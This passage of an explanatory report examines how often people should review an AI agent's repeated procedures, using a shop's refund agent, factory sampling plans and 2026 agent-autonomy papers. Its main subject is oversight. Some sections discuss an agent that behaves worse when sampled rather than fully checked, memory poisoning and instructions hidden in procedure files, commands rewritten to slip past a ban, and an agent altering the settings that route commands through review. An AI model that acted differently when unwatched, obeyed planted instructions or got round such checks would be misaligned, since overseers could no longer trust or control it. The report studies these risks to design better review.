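Harold Dodge, a quality engineer at Bell Telephone Laboratories, published a solution to this problem for factories in *A Sampling Inspection Plan for Continuous Production* (1943). *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes* (Hryniewicz, 2011) reviews his plan and the many later ones based on it. The inspector begins by checking every item. After *i* good items in a row, she checks only an unbiased sample, a fraction *f* of the items. As soon as she finds a defective one, she goes back to checking every item and restarts the count.

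The share of items she checks in the long run follows from the average length of each phase. Full checking lasts as long as it takes to get i clean runs in a row, which is the average A(N) worked out for the reset rule, with N = i. Sampling lasts 1/(f × e) runs on average, since each run has a chance f of being checked and a chance e of being wrong. Dividing the checked runs by all the runs and simplifying gives

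share checked = f / (f + (1 − f)(1 − e)^i)

With i = 29 and f = 0.1, the supervisor checks about 17% of refunds (67 a month) if the procedure fails 2% of the time, and 70% (281 a month) if it fails 10% of the time. The checking rate adjusts without anyone having to estimate the failure rate. The plan also limits how many wrong refunds go out. Few do when the procedure rarely fails, or when it fails so often that nearly every refund is checked. The worst case with these settings is a failure rate of about 6.9%, at which 3.7% of all refunds go out wrong.

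A longer count suits the shop's break-even rate of 3% better. With i = 100 and one check in ten, the plan would cost about $17,100, $26,400 and $22,500 in the three columns of the table. Compared with checking every run, it saves about $3,500 when the procedure is good and costs about the same when it is bad. In the last column it costs less than all four policies. After the failure rate rises to 10%, it takes an average of 111 runs, or about eight days, for sampling to catch an error and full checking to resume. About ten wrong refunds go out unreviewed in that time.

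Dodge chose f based on how likely the inspector is to miss such a change. If the failure rate jumps to e, the chance that no sample is rejected in N runs is (1 − f × e)^N. If the shop wants a 95% chance of noticing a jump to 10% within a month (400 refunds), it needs to check about one refund in twelve, allowing for the errors the supervisor misses.

### Where the factory assumptions fail

Dodge's formulas assume that the process is in statistical control. Derman, Johns and Lieberman, in *Continuous Sampling Procedures Without Control*, define this to mean that every item has the same probability of being defective, independently of the others. Agent runs often break both conditions. They resemble each other, so their failures are not independent, and the failure rate changes when a payment system, a model or a customer's habits change.

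Lieberman (1953), in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan*, proved that the plan still guarantees a limit without statistical control, but a higher one. Hryniewicz gives it as (1/f − 1)/(1/f + i). This is the error rate of a procedure that works perfectly while the supervisor checks every run and fails every time once she starts sampling. With i = 29 and f = 0.1, the procedure completes 29 good refunds, then issues nine bad ones on average before she samples the tenth and finds it wrong. Nine bad refunds in every 39 is 23%, compared with the 3.7% that Dodge's assumptions give.

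Statisticians have criticised this limit as unrealistic because reaching it takes what Hryniewicz calls an "evil demon". A machine tool's output doesn't depend on whether it is being inspected, but an agent's may change if its instructions mention approval only during full checking. Even with a much milder effect than the demon's, such as a procedure failing 1% of the time under full checking and 10% under sampling, 6.7% of the refunds sent out would be wrong, nearly twice the limit for a constant failure rate.

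Hryniewicz considers a sudden jump from an acceptable rate to an unacceptable one much more realistic, and the change of payment provider is an example. Dodge's plan handles such a jump reasonably well, as the eight-day delay shows.

The plan also assumes that inspection is accurate. If the supervisor misses one error in ten, she checks 63% of the refunds from a procedure that fails 10% of the time, instead of 70%, because the errors she misses don't trigger full checking. The share of refunds that go out wrong rises from 3.0% to 4.3%. A factory can also replace a defective part before it ships, but the supervisor can correct a wrong refund in time only if she holds sampled refunds until she has checked them. If she checks after a refund takes effect, she learns just as much about the procedure, but the shop may already have lost the $150.

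Finally, the formulas describe long production runs. Mayureesawan simulated lines of 200 to 15,000 items and found that the formulas for Dodge's plan were very good approximations at every setting tested once the line reached 2,000 items. The shop reaches that number in five months, but a procedure that runs five times a year will not reach it in practice.

### Later versions of the plan

Returning to full checking after a single defect can be disruptive, so Dodge and his colleague Torrey published a gentler version in 1951. After one defect, the inspector keeps sampling and returns to full checking only if she finds another within a set number of sampled items, usually i. This tolerates an occasional stray defect but reacts more slowly to a real decline in quality, so they added a rule that she also check the four items immediately after the defect.

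Lieberman and Solomon proposed a version in 1955 in which checking becomes lighter as the record grows. The supervisor might check every second refund, then every fourth, then every eighth, moving up a level after each stretch without failures and back one level after a failure. A stricter variant returns to full checking after any failure. This suits agents better because a change of model or payment system can suddenly break a procedure, and moving back one level at a time would leave most of the bad refunds unchecked for longer.

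Belyaev's 1975 plan, which Hryniewicz also covers, is harder to pass by luck than the reset rule, because a failure doesn't cancel the runs still required. If the target is 34 clean runs and the tenth run fails, the supervisor adds another 34 to the 24 remaining, so the procedure now needs 58. Each clean run reduces the number remaining by one, while each failure raises it by 33. If the procedure fails more often than once in 34 runs, the number remaining grows on average.

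One in 34 is 2.94%, almost exactly the shop's break-even rate. If the supervisor caught every error, a procedure that fails 2% of the time would clear its debt after about 106 reviews on average. One that fails 10% of the time has only about a 3% chance of ever clearing it, but one that fails 5% of the time, closer to the break-even rate, still has about a 30% chance. Any procedure that clears its debt returns to full checking at its next sampled failure and must then clear a new debt.

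### Setting a cap from a loss budget

A shop can also decide how much it is willing to lose before someone looks again, and work back to a number of runs. The expected loss over a stretch of unreviewed runs is

expected loss = cap × estimated failure rate × loss per error

After ten clean runs, the estimated failure rate with a uniform prior is 1 in 12. The expected loss from five unreviewed refunds is then 5 × 1/12 × $150, or about $62. That average combines a 69% chance that the shop loses nothing with a 31% chance of at least one error, where the average loss is $200.

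If the shop will accept an expected loss of B between checks, rearranging the formula gives a cap of B(N + 2)/L unreviewed runs after N clean runs. The table sets B at $100 and rounds the caps down. Its middle column uses the highest failure rate consistent with the record at 95% confidence instead of the average estimate.

| Clean runs so far | Cap, average estimate, $150 per error | Cap, 95% bound, $150 per error | Cap, average estimate, $1,500 per error |
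|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| 30 | 21 | 7 | 2 |
| 60 | 41 | 13 | 4 |
| 100 | 68 | 22 | 6 |
| 200 | 134 | 44 | 13 |

The cap on unreviewed runs grows roughly in line with the number of clean runs on record and shrinks in proportion to the harm an error would do. When an error costs $1,500, ten clean runs don't justify even one unreviewed run. The 95% bound gives caps about a third as large as the average estimate does. It is the safer choice for a new procedure because the average estimate depends on an untested prior.

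Both estimates assume that circumstances stay the same. Two hundred clean refunds through the old payment provider justify a cap of 134 only while the shop keeps that provider. If the shop switches providers and every refund then fails, 134 of them cost $20,100. The shop therefore needs a fixed ceiling on the cap. If it can't afford to lose more than $3,000 before someone notices, the cap should never exceed 20, however long the record grows. The cap should also return to its starting value whenever someone edits the procedure or replaces a system it relies on.

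A cap on unreviewed runs needs a time limit too. For a task that comes up five times a year, a cap of 41 would allow about eight years without human review. A simple rule would be to have a person review the procedure after 41 runs or three months, whichever comes first.

The cap determines when the supervisor reviews refunds, but not how many she reviews. If she checks one refund after every eight, the work costs about 44 cents per refund, but a procedure that fails 10% of the time has a 91% chance of passing each check. If she goes back over all eight, the work costs as much as reviewing every refund, but customers no longer wait for her, and she can still correct reversible mistakes. Checking exactly every tenth refund in Dodge's plan is equivalent to a fixed cap of nine with a one-refund check. Such a light check is useful because the plan returns to full checking after a failure.

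Running under a cap also builds a record slowly. Suppose the shop starts with ten clean runs, uses the caps based on the average estimate and checks one refund at the end of each stretch. Even with no failures, it would need about 3,450 refunds, or nearly nine months, to reach 100 clean runs. The supervisor could do the same 90 reviews in a week for the same $360. It makes more sense to review heavily at first and introduce the cap once the record is long enough to support a useful one.

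### Choosing which runs to check

So far the supervisor has picked refunds to review without considering how risky each one looks. She would catch more errors for the same money if she knew which ones were doubtful. *READY or Not*, published by Scale AI in September 2026, tests how well an agent's stated confidence identifies doubtful cases.

The test used 750 questions about hospital records, such as whether an intensive-care patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. For each question, the agent had to find the evidence, apply the clinical standard, choose one of four verdicts and state its confidence as a percentage. Verdicts above a confidence threshold stood without review, and a clinician reviewed the rest. If each review has a fixed price, the average cost per case is the cost of running the agent plus the review price times the share of cases reviewed. The cheapest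 policy therefore reaches the required reliability with the fewest reviews.

The researchers tested 16 systems, choosing a threshold for each on half of the cases and testing it on the other half. They set a reliability target of 76% and assumed that clinicians would correctly judge 90% of the cases sent to them. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate alone, at 72.8% and 72.5%, but 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases had to go to review, compared with 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. Sonnet 5's confidence was a better guide to its mistakes. By the paper's figures, about 84% of its unreviewed verdicts were right, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4.

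Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five different confidence values, and none of them met the requirement as a threshold, so every case went to review. GLM-5.2 sent the fewest cases to review, 10.9%, and reached 76.2% on the test half, but it failed to qualify because the lower confidence limit on that figure was 72.5%.

The results depend heavily on the 90% figure, which the researchers assumed rather than measured. They repeated the analysis with other values, using 31 reliability targets for each of the 16 systems, for a total of 496 policies.

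| Assumed success rate of reviewers | Average share of cases sent to review | Policies that qualified, out of 496 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 38.9% | 463 |
| 95% | 44.6% | 467 |
| 90% | 53.0% | 469 |
| 85% | 65.1% | 472 |
| 80% | 76.3% | 318 |

Lowering the assumed success rate from 90% to 80% raises the review burden by 23 percentage points. At 80%, most policies require review of every case, and no policy that lets the agent handle any cases without review meets a target above 77.5%.

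In the shop's cost model, by contrast, the shop should review less when reviewers are worse. If the supervisor caught only half of the wrong refunds, the break-even failure rate would rise from 3% to 5.3%. The results differ because *READY or Not* sets a reliability target to be met whatever the cost, while the cost model compares the cost of each review with the loss it prevents. An organisation with a fixed target can therefore end up buying more reviews as their quality falls. At that point it would do better to spend the money on improving the procedure or the reviewing.

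The paper offers a way to check the assumption by calculating the lowest reviewer success rate at which each policy would still qualify. That rate is 67.7% for Sonnet 5 and 80.5% for GPT-5.4. An organisation can measure whether its own reviewers reach the relevant rate. It should test them on the cases the agent sends, since those may be harder than average.

The share of cases sent to review also depends on what counts as success. In 21.9% of the runs, the researchers recorded a serious fault in how the agent worked, sometimes even though its verdict was correct. When they counted those runs as failures, the average share of cases sent to review rose from 53.0% to 69.8%. In the refund procedure, an equivalent fault would be issuing a correct refund without checking the customer's order history. If the shop counts only the final result, it will set its review rate too low for the cases where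 that shortcut matters.

A simple rule based on the type of case can work as well as one based on confidence. The researchers also tried sending every "indeterminate" verdict to a clinician and applying the threshold only to the rest. This needed slightly fewer reviews on average, 48.9% compared with 53.0%, because the indeterminate verdicts were wrong more often. The researchers had expected it to waste reviews. The shop could do the same with refunds that involve gift vouchers or changed addresses, once its record shows that they cause problems. It would need to revisit the rule, because the rule would keep sending those refunds to the supervisor even after someone had fixed the cause.

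Another option is to have a small model check every run first, though model review also takes compute. *Jev-LiteMAS* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) measured three multi-agent systems and found that choosing the next agent and reviewing the work accounted for 31.7% to 43.5% of the text the language models processed. In the paper's own design, a small model screens each piece of work by answering only "pass" or "escalate", and a full language model reviews whatever is escalated. The screen caught 91% to 95% of planted errors, and the two stages together used 15% to 22% less language-model text than having the full model review everything.

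Suppose the procedure fails 2% of the time and the shop uses such a screen, at 10 cents a refund, to choose which refunds the supervisor reviews. If the screen flagged 90% of wrong refunds and 10% of good ones, she would review about 12% of all refunds. Screening and review together would cost 56 cents per refund and prevent $2.43 of losses, so review would be worth its cost even at failure rates well below the 3% break-even rate. The total cost, including the errors that still get through, would be about $1.13 per refund, compared with $3 for checking nothing and $4.30 for checking everything.

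That depends on the screen catching real errors as reliably as planted ones. If a wrong refund looks like an ordinary double click, the screen may pass it for the same reason the agent issued it. A supervisor who sees only flagged refunds will never find these errors, so she should also check a small random sample of the refunds that passed.

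## The promotion rules that published systems use

The shop could copy a promotion rule from an existing system. *Playful Agentic Robot Learning* (Zhang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes robots that practise tasks of their own choosing in simulation and save the code that works. *From Memory to Skills* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes MSCE (Memory–Skill Co-Evolution), which turns patterns in an agent's past work into procedures. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026) sets out a common format for recording work that people and agents share. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, explains in *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy* how a customer can widen an agent's permissions as the agent's score improves. *Learning by Doing* (Chalef, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes Zep Agent Skills, a commercial service that writes procedures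 from agents' logs. *The Digital Apprentice*, also by Taneja and Weber, has a different rule from their count of clean approvals.

| System | Evidence counted | Threshold | Who authorises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot library (Zhang and colleagues) | Success of tasks that use the procedure | Three uses, at least half successful | Software |
| MSCE (Tang and colleagues) | Smoothed success rate | Above 0.6 after at least one run | Software |
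| *The Digital Apprentice* | Share of outputs a person corrects, plus an optional quality score | Lower than three batches earlier, and within a fixed limit | A person, on record |
| CHAP (Shahid and colleagues) | Overrides, rejections, abstentions, incidents, policy violations | Each organisation sets its own | People in roles the organisation names |
| Pheo's approval software (Taneja and Weber) | Clean approvals in a row for one type of action | Depends on the tolerated failure rate; 13 of 33 types never qualify | Software, after enough human approvals |
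| Graduated autonomy (AWS) | Weighted score over the last 50 actions | Five points above the bottom of the next band | Software |
| Zep Agent Skills (Chalef and colleagues) | Successes that someone other than the agent confirms | One success for admission | Software by default, a person in manual mode |

These publications show what the designers chose but contain little evidence that the choices work. Readers can still calculate how most of the rules would treat a good procedure and a bad one. In the robot library, MSCE and Zep, the rules mostly affect which procedures an agent finds and prefers. In the other systems, they affect what the agent may do without asking.

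### Three uses, half of them successful

The robots practise tasks such as pulling a drawer handle or sliding a shoe across the floor. A language model writes a program for each attempt. If the attempt succeeds, the system saves the reusable parts as "experimental" procedures. A procedure becomes "verified" once it has been used at least three times and has a success rate of at least 0.5. The system presents verified procedures to the planning model first, but the model can use both kinds.

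A procedure that succeeds only 30% of the time has about a 22% chance (3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³) of passing at its third use, when it needs two or three successes. It can also pass later, for example with two successes in four uses. If the system checks after every use, the chance of passing by the tenth is about 41%. In the simulator, passing only moves the procedure higher on a list, but at the shop such a procedure would get seven refunds in ten wrong.

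The threshold is also stricter for robots than it would be for refunds. Using their practised procedures, the robots completed 38% of the test tasks in one simulator, and only 20% of those that involved opening something. Each attempt called saved procedures about 13 times on average. Zhang and colleagues trace an example in which two procedures gained credit because the whole drawer-pulling task succeeded. A procedure that finds the handle perfectly would presumably lose credit whenever a later step let go of the handle. A threshold of 0.9 might therefore exclude nearly all procedures, including ones that work.

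The success check is fairly strict. Where the simulator exposes the state of the scene, code reads it directly, and a program that crashes counts as a failure even if the drawer ends up open. Elsewhere the system uses a custom check or a model's judgement of the images.

Adding the practised library to another coding agent raised the agent's success rate in a separate simulator by 8.9 percentage points. This is good evidence that the library is useful, but the comparison was with having no library, so it doesn't show whether 0.5 is a better threshold than 0.3 or 0.8.

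### One success after probation

MSCE sets stricter requirements before a procedure enters the library and looser ones afterwards. The same pattern must first appear in at least two separate episodes, where an episode is a stretch of work that receives one feedback score. If a user corrects the agent, the correction extends the current episode, so a mistake and its repair don't count as two pieces of evidence.

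The system then calculates a "gain", which is the average value of the steps that followed the pattern minus the average value of comparable steps that did not. If there are no comparable steps, it subtracts 0.5 instead. The gain must be positive, and recent evidence must still fit the procedure. A program also checks that the draft cites real log entries and names only tools that appear in them.

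A draft that passes starts on probation and becomes active when its smoothed success rate exceeds 0.6. Tang and colleagues set the minimum number of runs at one, so a single success is enough, since it gives a rate of 2/3. A procedure that fails 30% of the time has a 70% chance of becoming active after its first run, and one that fails 70% of the time has a 30% chance. If the first run fails, the procedure needs three successes in a row to become active. Even if the two earlier episodes count as runs, the record is far too short to end review.

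The value of a step depends on how the work ended. Where no automatic check exists, a language model reads the user's feedback and scores the episode from −1 to 1 on whether it met the goal (45% of the total), how well the agent worked (30%) and how satisfied the user seems (25%). Suppose a customer orders two coffee grinders and thanks the shop's agent for quickly refunding one. If she had wanted both, she would discover the mistake only when one parcel arrived. The model might give full marks for the agent's work and the customer's satisfaction. Even if it gave zero for the goal, the total would be 0.55, above the 0.5 baseline.

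Tang and colleagues tested written feedback by having Anthropic's Opus 4.7 play a human mentor and comment on failed training runs. Success rates rose by up to 13.8 points in four of five areas of work and stayed the same in mathematics. But this mentor could see from an automatic check whether the agent had succeeded, while a customer writing a thank-you note has no such check.

In other experiments, removing the step that turns patterns into callable procedures lowered success rates by 6 to 12 points, and removing the filter that determines when a procedure applies lowered them by 1.5 to 4 points. Both parts seem to help, but neither experiment varied the 0.6 threshold. Tang and colleagues call their scores heuristic and warn that a promoted procedure isn't guaranteed to cause success.

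### A correction rate that must fall

*The Digital Apprentice* moves an agent through four levels of autonomy for each kind of work. The agent first watches people work and produces nothing. It then writes practice drafts, then drafts that take effect once a person approves them. At the last level it works alone and people step in only for exceptions. Starting the practice drafts requires only a person's authorisation. Each later move has these conditions:

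- The share of outputs that a person corrected is lower in the latest batch than it was three batches earlier.
- That share is no higher than a fixed limit.
- If the organisation has a validated quality scorer, enough of the outputs reach its pass mark.
- A person authorises the move, and the system records it.

Under the first condition, a procedure that never receives a correction can never move up. If the supervisor approves every refund without a correction, the correction rate is zero in every batch, so it can't fall.

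Very good procedures have a milder version of the same problem. With batches of 50, a procedure with a steady correction rate of 2% has about a 35% chance of showing an improvement in any given batch. At 0.2%, the chance is 9%. A poor procedure can pass more easily. If the fixed limit is 5%, a procedure that needs correction 10% of the time meets the first two conditions in about one batch in ten. At the shop, a batch of 50 takes about four days, so this would happen after about six weeks. The person who signs the authorisation would then be the only safeguard, unless the shop also had a quality scorer.

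For promotion, the shop needs to know how many errors remain, and a falling rate suggests only that an agent is learning from its corrections. The shop could fix the rule by requiring an improvement only when the earlier rate was above the limit. It should also use a larger batch, or one of the confidence limits from the statistical tests, to decide whether the remaining rate is really low.

The pilot in *The Digital Apprentice* compared ways of writing answers, with 40 to 60 prompts in each condition and a language model scoring the answers. It didn't test the promotion rule.

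### Rules that judge the whole agent

CHAP specifies what to record and lets each organisation set its own numerical criteria. An agent starts in shadow mode, where the system records its output but doesn't deliver it. In trial mode the output can reach customers, but a person reviews every result. In production mode the organisation decides what to review. An example policy from Shahid and colleagues requires full review for critical tasks and for any result where the agent's confidence is below 70%. Other results get spot checks if confidence is between 70% and 85%, and occasional sampling or no review if it is higher.

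The suggested requirements for promotion are a minimum number of tasks, no critical incidents and no policy violations. The rates at which people override or reject the agent's work must stay below set limits, and people in specified roles must sign off. The rate at which the agent declines to decide must fall within an expected range. A lower limit makes sense because an agent that never passes a case to a person may be failing to recognise the cases it can't handle.

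CHAP's record can also mark whether an override kept the agent's decision or replaced it. The supervisor keeps the decision if she only softens the wording of an email about a refund, but replaces it if she stops the cancellation. The correction rate in *The Digital Apprentice* treats both kinds of override alike. A shop that counted every softened email as a failure might never promote a procedure that always makes the right decision.

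CHAP's example combines the evidence from all the procedures that a version of an agent carries out, which can hide a bad procedure. If the shop's agent changes 900 addresses correctly and gets 10 of 100 refunds wrong, its overall failure rate is 1%, even though 10% of its refunds are wrong. The shop would need to apply the same rule to each procedure separately. CHAP is still a draft, and its two working implementations show that software can record the events, which is much easier than choosing safe limits.

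The AWS design also judges the whole agent. It combines five scores: accuracy (25%), safety, consistency and compliance (20% each), and efficiency (15%). Every agent starts with permission only to read and list. The top level, for scores from 91 to 100, gives full access with review only after the fact. To be promoted to it, an agent must hold a score of 96 across its last 50 actions. AWS doesn't mention a person approving the promotion, although the rate at which people reject the agent's proposals limits its safety score.

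An agent that scores 84 for accuracy and 100 for everything else reaches exactly 96. If the accuracy score is the share of tasks done correctly, an agent that gets 16% of its tasks wrong could qualify for full access. AWS guards against this kind of averaging for safety by setting a separate minimum that good scores elsewhere can't offset. The shop would need a similar minimum for accuracy. AWS offers the post's weights and bands as a starting template and gives no results from using them.

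### Actions that never qualify

Some actions may do so much harm when they go wrong that no realistic record could justify leaving them unreviewed. If an error cost the shop $150,000 instead of $150, the break-even failure rate would drop from about 3% to 0.003%. Ruling out a higher rate would take about 101,000 clean runs, or 21 years of refunds at 400 a month.

For their promotion rule, Taneja and Weber sort everything an agent can do into 33 types, such as editing documentation, running commands, changing access permissions and deploying software, and give each type a severity rank. Types ranked below 75 can qualify to run without review. The 13 types ranked 75 or above always require review or are prohibited.

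The software decides the type from the command the agent is about to run and ignores the procedure's file. This is sensible because a person who read and approved the file would often not have seen the kind of action that followed. Taneja and Weber recorded 144 commands that an agent ran while following 39 public procedures. Only two appeared word for word in the files, and 35% were of a type that appeared in none of the code in the relevant file.

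In another test, they used 53 procedures that a public registry had cleared as safe but that included one of the 13 types of action. The agent attempted such an action in 23 of them, and the software stopped it every time. The registry checks for malicious content, so clearing these procedures wasn't necessarily a mistake. Downloading a program and immediately running it is normal for an installer, but many organisations wouldn't want an agent to do it unattended.

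The ban only works if the software recognises the action. When Taneja and Weber rewrote dangerous commands in equivalent forms, the software identified 52% of them, averaged over eight ways of rewriting. It missed all three cases in which the agent downloaded a program in one step and ran it in another, because each step looked harmless alone. The shop would have the same problem if it banned unreviewed refunds above $500 and the agent issued two of $300. The test included forms that an ordinary agent might rarely produce, so 52% isn't an estimate of how often the ban works in practice.

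An agent with access to the computer could also change the settings that route its commands through the check. Taneja and Weber say that their software doesn't prevent this. The AWS design enforces permissions outside the agent's process, which is safer. It also usually hides forbidden tools from the agent, so the agent is unlikely to try them.

### How Zep decides that a run succeeded

Chalef and colleagues describe verification much more fully than the other publications do. They all work at Zep AI, which sells the service they describe. Zep stores each attempt at a task as a log of events with a reported outcome, and separately records how strong the evidence for that outcome is. The evidence may be missing, come from the agent itself, or come from an independent source such as a tool, an authorised person or an outside system. Only independent evidence counts as strong, and only a success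 with strong evidence can support a new procedure.

Zep rates the strength of evidence by who submits it. If an agent says its own work was independently verified, Zep still records this as the agent's own report. Confirmations from a tool or outside system count only after an organisation has registered it, and a person needs permission to verify outcomes. If two verifiers disagree about an attempt, Zep won't automatically admit a procedure based on it.

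Repeated attempts at the same task count as one piece of support. If an agent fails to issue a refund and then succeeds on a retry, both attempts involve the same customer and order, so the second adds little evidence that the procedure will work for anyone else. Without this rule, an agent that attempted one awkward refund several times could appear to have wide experience. The failed attempt stays in the log, and Zep can use it to describe what may go wrong, but not to justify a step in the procedure.

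These rules also guard against poisoned records, which are false or harmful entries that an attacker gets into an agent's memory. Poisoned procedures are more dangerous than poisoned facts because the agent follows procedures as instructions. Chalef and colleagues cite one attack that needs no access to the memory, since the attacker's ordinary requests lead the agent to write the harmful entries itself. They also cite a test in which instructions hidden in procedure files succeeded up to 80% of the time against leading models.

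Checking identities stops an attacker from simply claiming that a bad run succeeded, but a genuine verifier can still confirm the wrong thing. Chalef and colleagues acknowledge that Zep does not prove a result true. Suppose a customer writes that the shop's policy is to refund first and check the order history later. The agent complies, and the payment system confirms the refund. Because the payment system is a registered verifier, the log now contains a strongly verified success for a procedure that skips the check.

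Zep has other defences against this. Its models should treat everything in a log as information and never as instructions, and scanners look for commands from outside. If someone later finds and deletes the bad entry, every procedure that cites it becomes unavailable at once. But the scanners rely partly on language models, and none of the evaluation's six questions concerns attacks. For now, the shop would be wise to register a verifier only for what it can observe, and to ask the supervisor or the customer whether a refund was right.

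### From log to library

After a verified success, Zep uses one language model to draft a procedure, which must cite the log events that support each claim. Ordinary code checks that those events exist. A second model then checks whether they support the claims and compares the draft with existing procedures. Scanners check for customers' names, passwords and other details specific to a single case. If only one task supports the draft, the steps may not contain any identifiers from that task, and the procedure may apply only to the tools and settings in that task's log.

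The draft then goes through admission checks on the strength of the evidence, the conditions for use, conflicts with other procedures and any tests the organisation requires. Zep doesn't run the draft, because that would require access to each customer's tools, but an organisation can run its own tests and send back the results. A draft that fails a check can't be admitted automatically and may wait for a person to review it.

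By default, Zep admits any draft that passes. In manual mode, a person must approve each one. An organisation can also combine the two, for example by admitting drafts automatically for some kinds of task and requiring approval for any procedure that uses the refund tool. Approval must come from a person who has logged in, so a program can't give it with an access key. Sharing a procedure with another part of the organisation always requires a person.

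An admitted procedure has one of three grades. It is "provisional" if one task supports it and "corroborated" if two or more do. It becomes "established" when its trust value reaches a threshold that the organisation sets. The trust value is the lower end of a 95% Wilson interval for the success rate, calculated only from uses with strong evidence. With no failures, it equals n/(n + 3.84) after n uses. One success gives 21% and ten give 72%. It takes 35 successes to reach 90% and 73 to reach 95%. This test is demanding and much closer to the statistical theory than the rules of the robot library or MSCE.

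However, the agent can use a provisional procedure straight away. What changes first is its position in the search results, which depends on how well its description matches the task and on a search weight:

w = (k × n/(n + 1) + s)/(k + t)

Here n is the number of tasks that support the procedure, t is the number of verified uses and s is how many of those succeeded. The constant k determines how much the original support counts relative to later results. Chalef and colleagues give no value for k, so suppose it is 4. A procedure based on one refund starts with a weight of 0.5, and one based on four starts with 0.8. If the first procedure then succeeds in all five uses, its weight rises to 0.78. If it instead fails in both of its first two uses, its weight falls to 0.33.

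A low weight offers little protection when a procedure has no alternatives. If the library has only one procedure for double charges, the agent will find it first whatever its weight. The shop's own software, not the grade or the weight, determines whether a person checks the refund. If that software lets the agent issue refunds without that check, automatic admission amounts to promotion after one success, as in Voyager, though with a more trustworthy verifier.

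### What Zep's benchmarks measured

Chalef and colleagues had a strong model, Claude Opus 5.5, attempt each task in three sets of simulated office and customer-service work. Zep wrote procedures from the model's successful attempts. Three cheaper models then attempted the same tasks with and without the procedures, at up to three levels of reasoning effort. The procedures raised the success rate in all 26 comparisons, by 4.5 to 18.8 percentage points.

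Most of the gain came from tasks that Opus had solved. Opus attempted each task in the banking set four times. The cheaper models gained 17 points on tasks it had solved every time and 0.6 points on those it had never solved. The procedures thus helped a weaker model repeat a stronger model's work. In a separate experiment with household tasks, a small model learned from its own runs and then worked in rooms it had not seen before. Its success rate rose from 42.8% to 75.4% when its instructions contained an unrelated worked example, and from 74.6% to 82.8% when they contained a relevant one.

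These results show the effect of the procedures but do not test the rule that admitted them, because admission was always automatic and was never compared with manual approval or with waiting for a second success. In the three main sets, the researchers also froze the library before the cheaper models used it and gave those models a list of procedures instead of Zep's search, so the search weights and later changes of grade did not contribute to the gains.

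The verifier was also better than most organisations could expect to have. Each set of tasks came with an automatic checker that tested whether the agent had done the work correctly, and the shop has no such checker for refunds.

Some procedures did harm. In each comparison on the largest set, which had 625 tasks, the model usually solved 73 to 94 tasks with the procedures but not without them, and 14 to 32 without them but not with them. In another set, Chalef and colleagues traced one loss to two similar tasks, one asking for songs the user had "liked and downloaded" and the other for songs "liked or downloaded". Zep merged them into one procedure that kept the same rule for both. The merged procedure could be wrong even if both source runs succeeded, so successful source runs aren't enough to show that a procedure works.

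### Whether a person must sign off

*The Digital Apprentice* and CHAP require a person to approve each promotion. Zep makes approval optional, and in the remaining systems software applies the rule. The companies' positions suit their products. Pheo sells approval software, and Zep's service looks better the sooner its procedures come into use. AWS's post recommends an AWS product for most parts of the design. Shahid and colleagues work at Brightbeam AI, which publishes CHAP, and several MSCE researchers work at MemTensor, which publishes the MSCE code. Zhang and colleagues are mostly at the University of California, Berkeley. These commercial ties don't make the arguments wrong, but they are a reason to look for evidence from people who have no related product to sell.

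One reason to require a person's signature is accountability. If a promoted procedure cancels hundreds of orders by mistake, the shop needs to know who decided that it could run alone and on what evidence. Someone also has to decide how much risk is acceptable, which Shahid and colleagues point out a protocol can't do for every field. The person signing may also know things that the record doesn't contain. A supervisor who has heard that the shop will change its payment provider next month can refuse to promote a procedure even if it has 200 clean runs. A signature matters most when an error is irreversible, because demoting the procedure afterwards won't undo it.

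The main argument against requiring human approval is delay. Chalef and colleagues made automatic admission the default so that a procedure could help on the next run. They add that some tasks are so rare that the first success may be the only evidence for a long time, and a service that waited for more would leave the agent without a procedure. Volume is also a problem, since Zep wrote 275 procedures for the largest of its three sets of tasks. Reading them at ten minutes each would take 46 hours, and every revision would need another review. People who face such a queue may approve procedures without reading them, which Shahid and colleagues list among the problems that CHAP can't prevent.

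The argument about rare tasks is stronger against requiring more runs than against requiring a supervisor's signature, because a supervisor can approve a procedure on the day the agent writes it, after a single success. The agent can also use the procedure before it is promoted, if the shop admits it at once and keeps reviewing its runs. For a task that comes up five times a year, those reviews cost $20. Automatic admission is reasonable if the shop's software holds each result for review.

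A signature for promotion is also cheap compared with the evidence it depends on. The shop needs about 100 clean runs before it stops reviewing refunds, and checking those runs costs at least $400. Reading the record and signing takes ten minutes, which adds $4. But the signature can't replace the runs, because a supervisor who approves unreviewed refunds after one success has little evidence about the failure rate beyond that one run.

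## Experiments on when to promote a procedure

*SKILL.nb* (El Hattami, Chapados and Pal, 2026) compares these rules with stricter or looser ones, as part of a larger set of experiments with agents that work on websites. All three authors work at ServiceNow, which sells software for automating office work. The publications that the rules come from do not make this comparison.

The SKILL.nb system stores each procedure as a notebook, a file that combines written instructions with runnable code and its output. A procedure is provisional while the system is validating it and released once the agent can find and use it. A retired procedure no longer appears in the agent's searches but stays on file. Release amounts to promotion because nobody reviews the runs of a released procedure.

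### How a procedure runs

In this format, the shop's refund procedure might have five steps, from opening the customer's account to replying to her. Each step has a one-line intent, a written method and sometimes code. Ordinary code also checks the page before and after each step, reading details such as the web address, a form field or a confirmation message. El Hattami and colleagues call these checks gates.

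For each step, the agent tries the code first. If the check after the step fails, it follows the written method, and if that fails too, it works out the step from the intent alone. If the check before a step fails because the page has changed, the agent tries to repair the step immediately. If a quarter or more of the steps need help in one run, it replans the rest of the task. A run that still can't finish counts as a failure, and the stored procedure stays the same until the system validates a fix.

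This order of attempts suits steps that the agent can safely repeat, but issuing a refund is not one of them. If the code pays the customer but the confirmation page loads too slowly for the check to find it, the agent may move on to the written method and refund the customer again. The shop would need a check that looks for an existing refund before any second attempt.

### Repeating a task that worked once

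El Hattami and colleagues tested the systems on WebArena-Verified, a benchmark of 812 tasks on websites including an online shop, a map service and GitLab, where programmers store and review code. Every system ran on the same model, GPT-5.3-Codex, and started with nothing saved. SKILL.nb completed 53.7% of the tasks. The next best system, ReasoningBank, which saves written lessons from past tasks, completed 49.8%. A gap that large would arise by chance about 3% of the time if the two were equally good. On Mind2Web, a second set of web tasks, no system completed even 5%, so those results provide little evidence about routine use.

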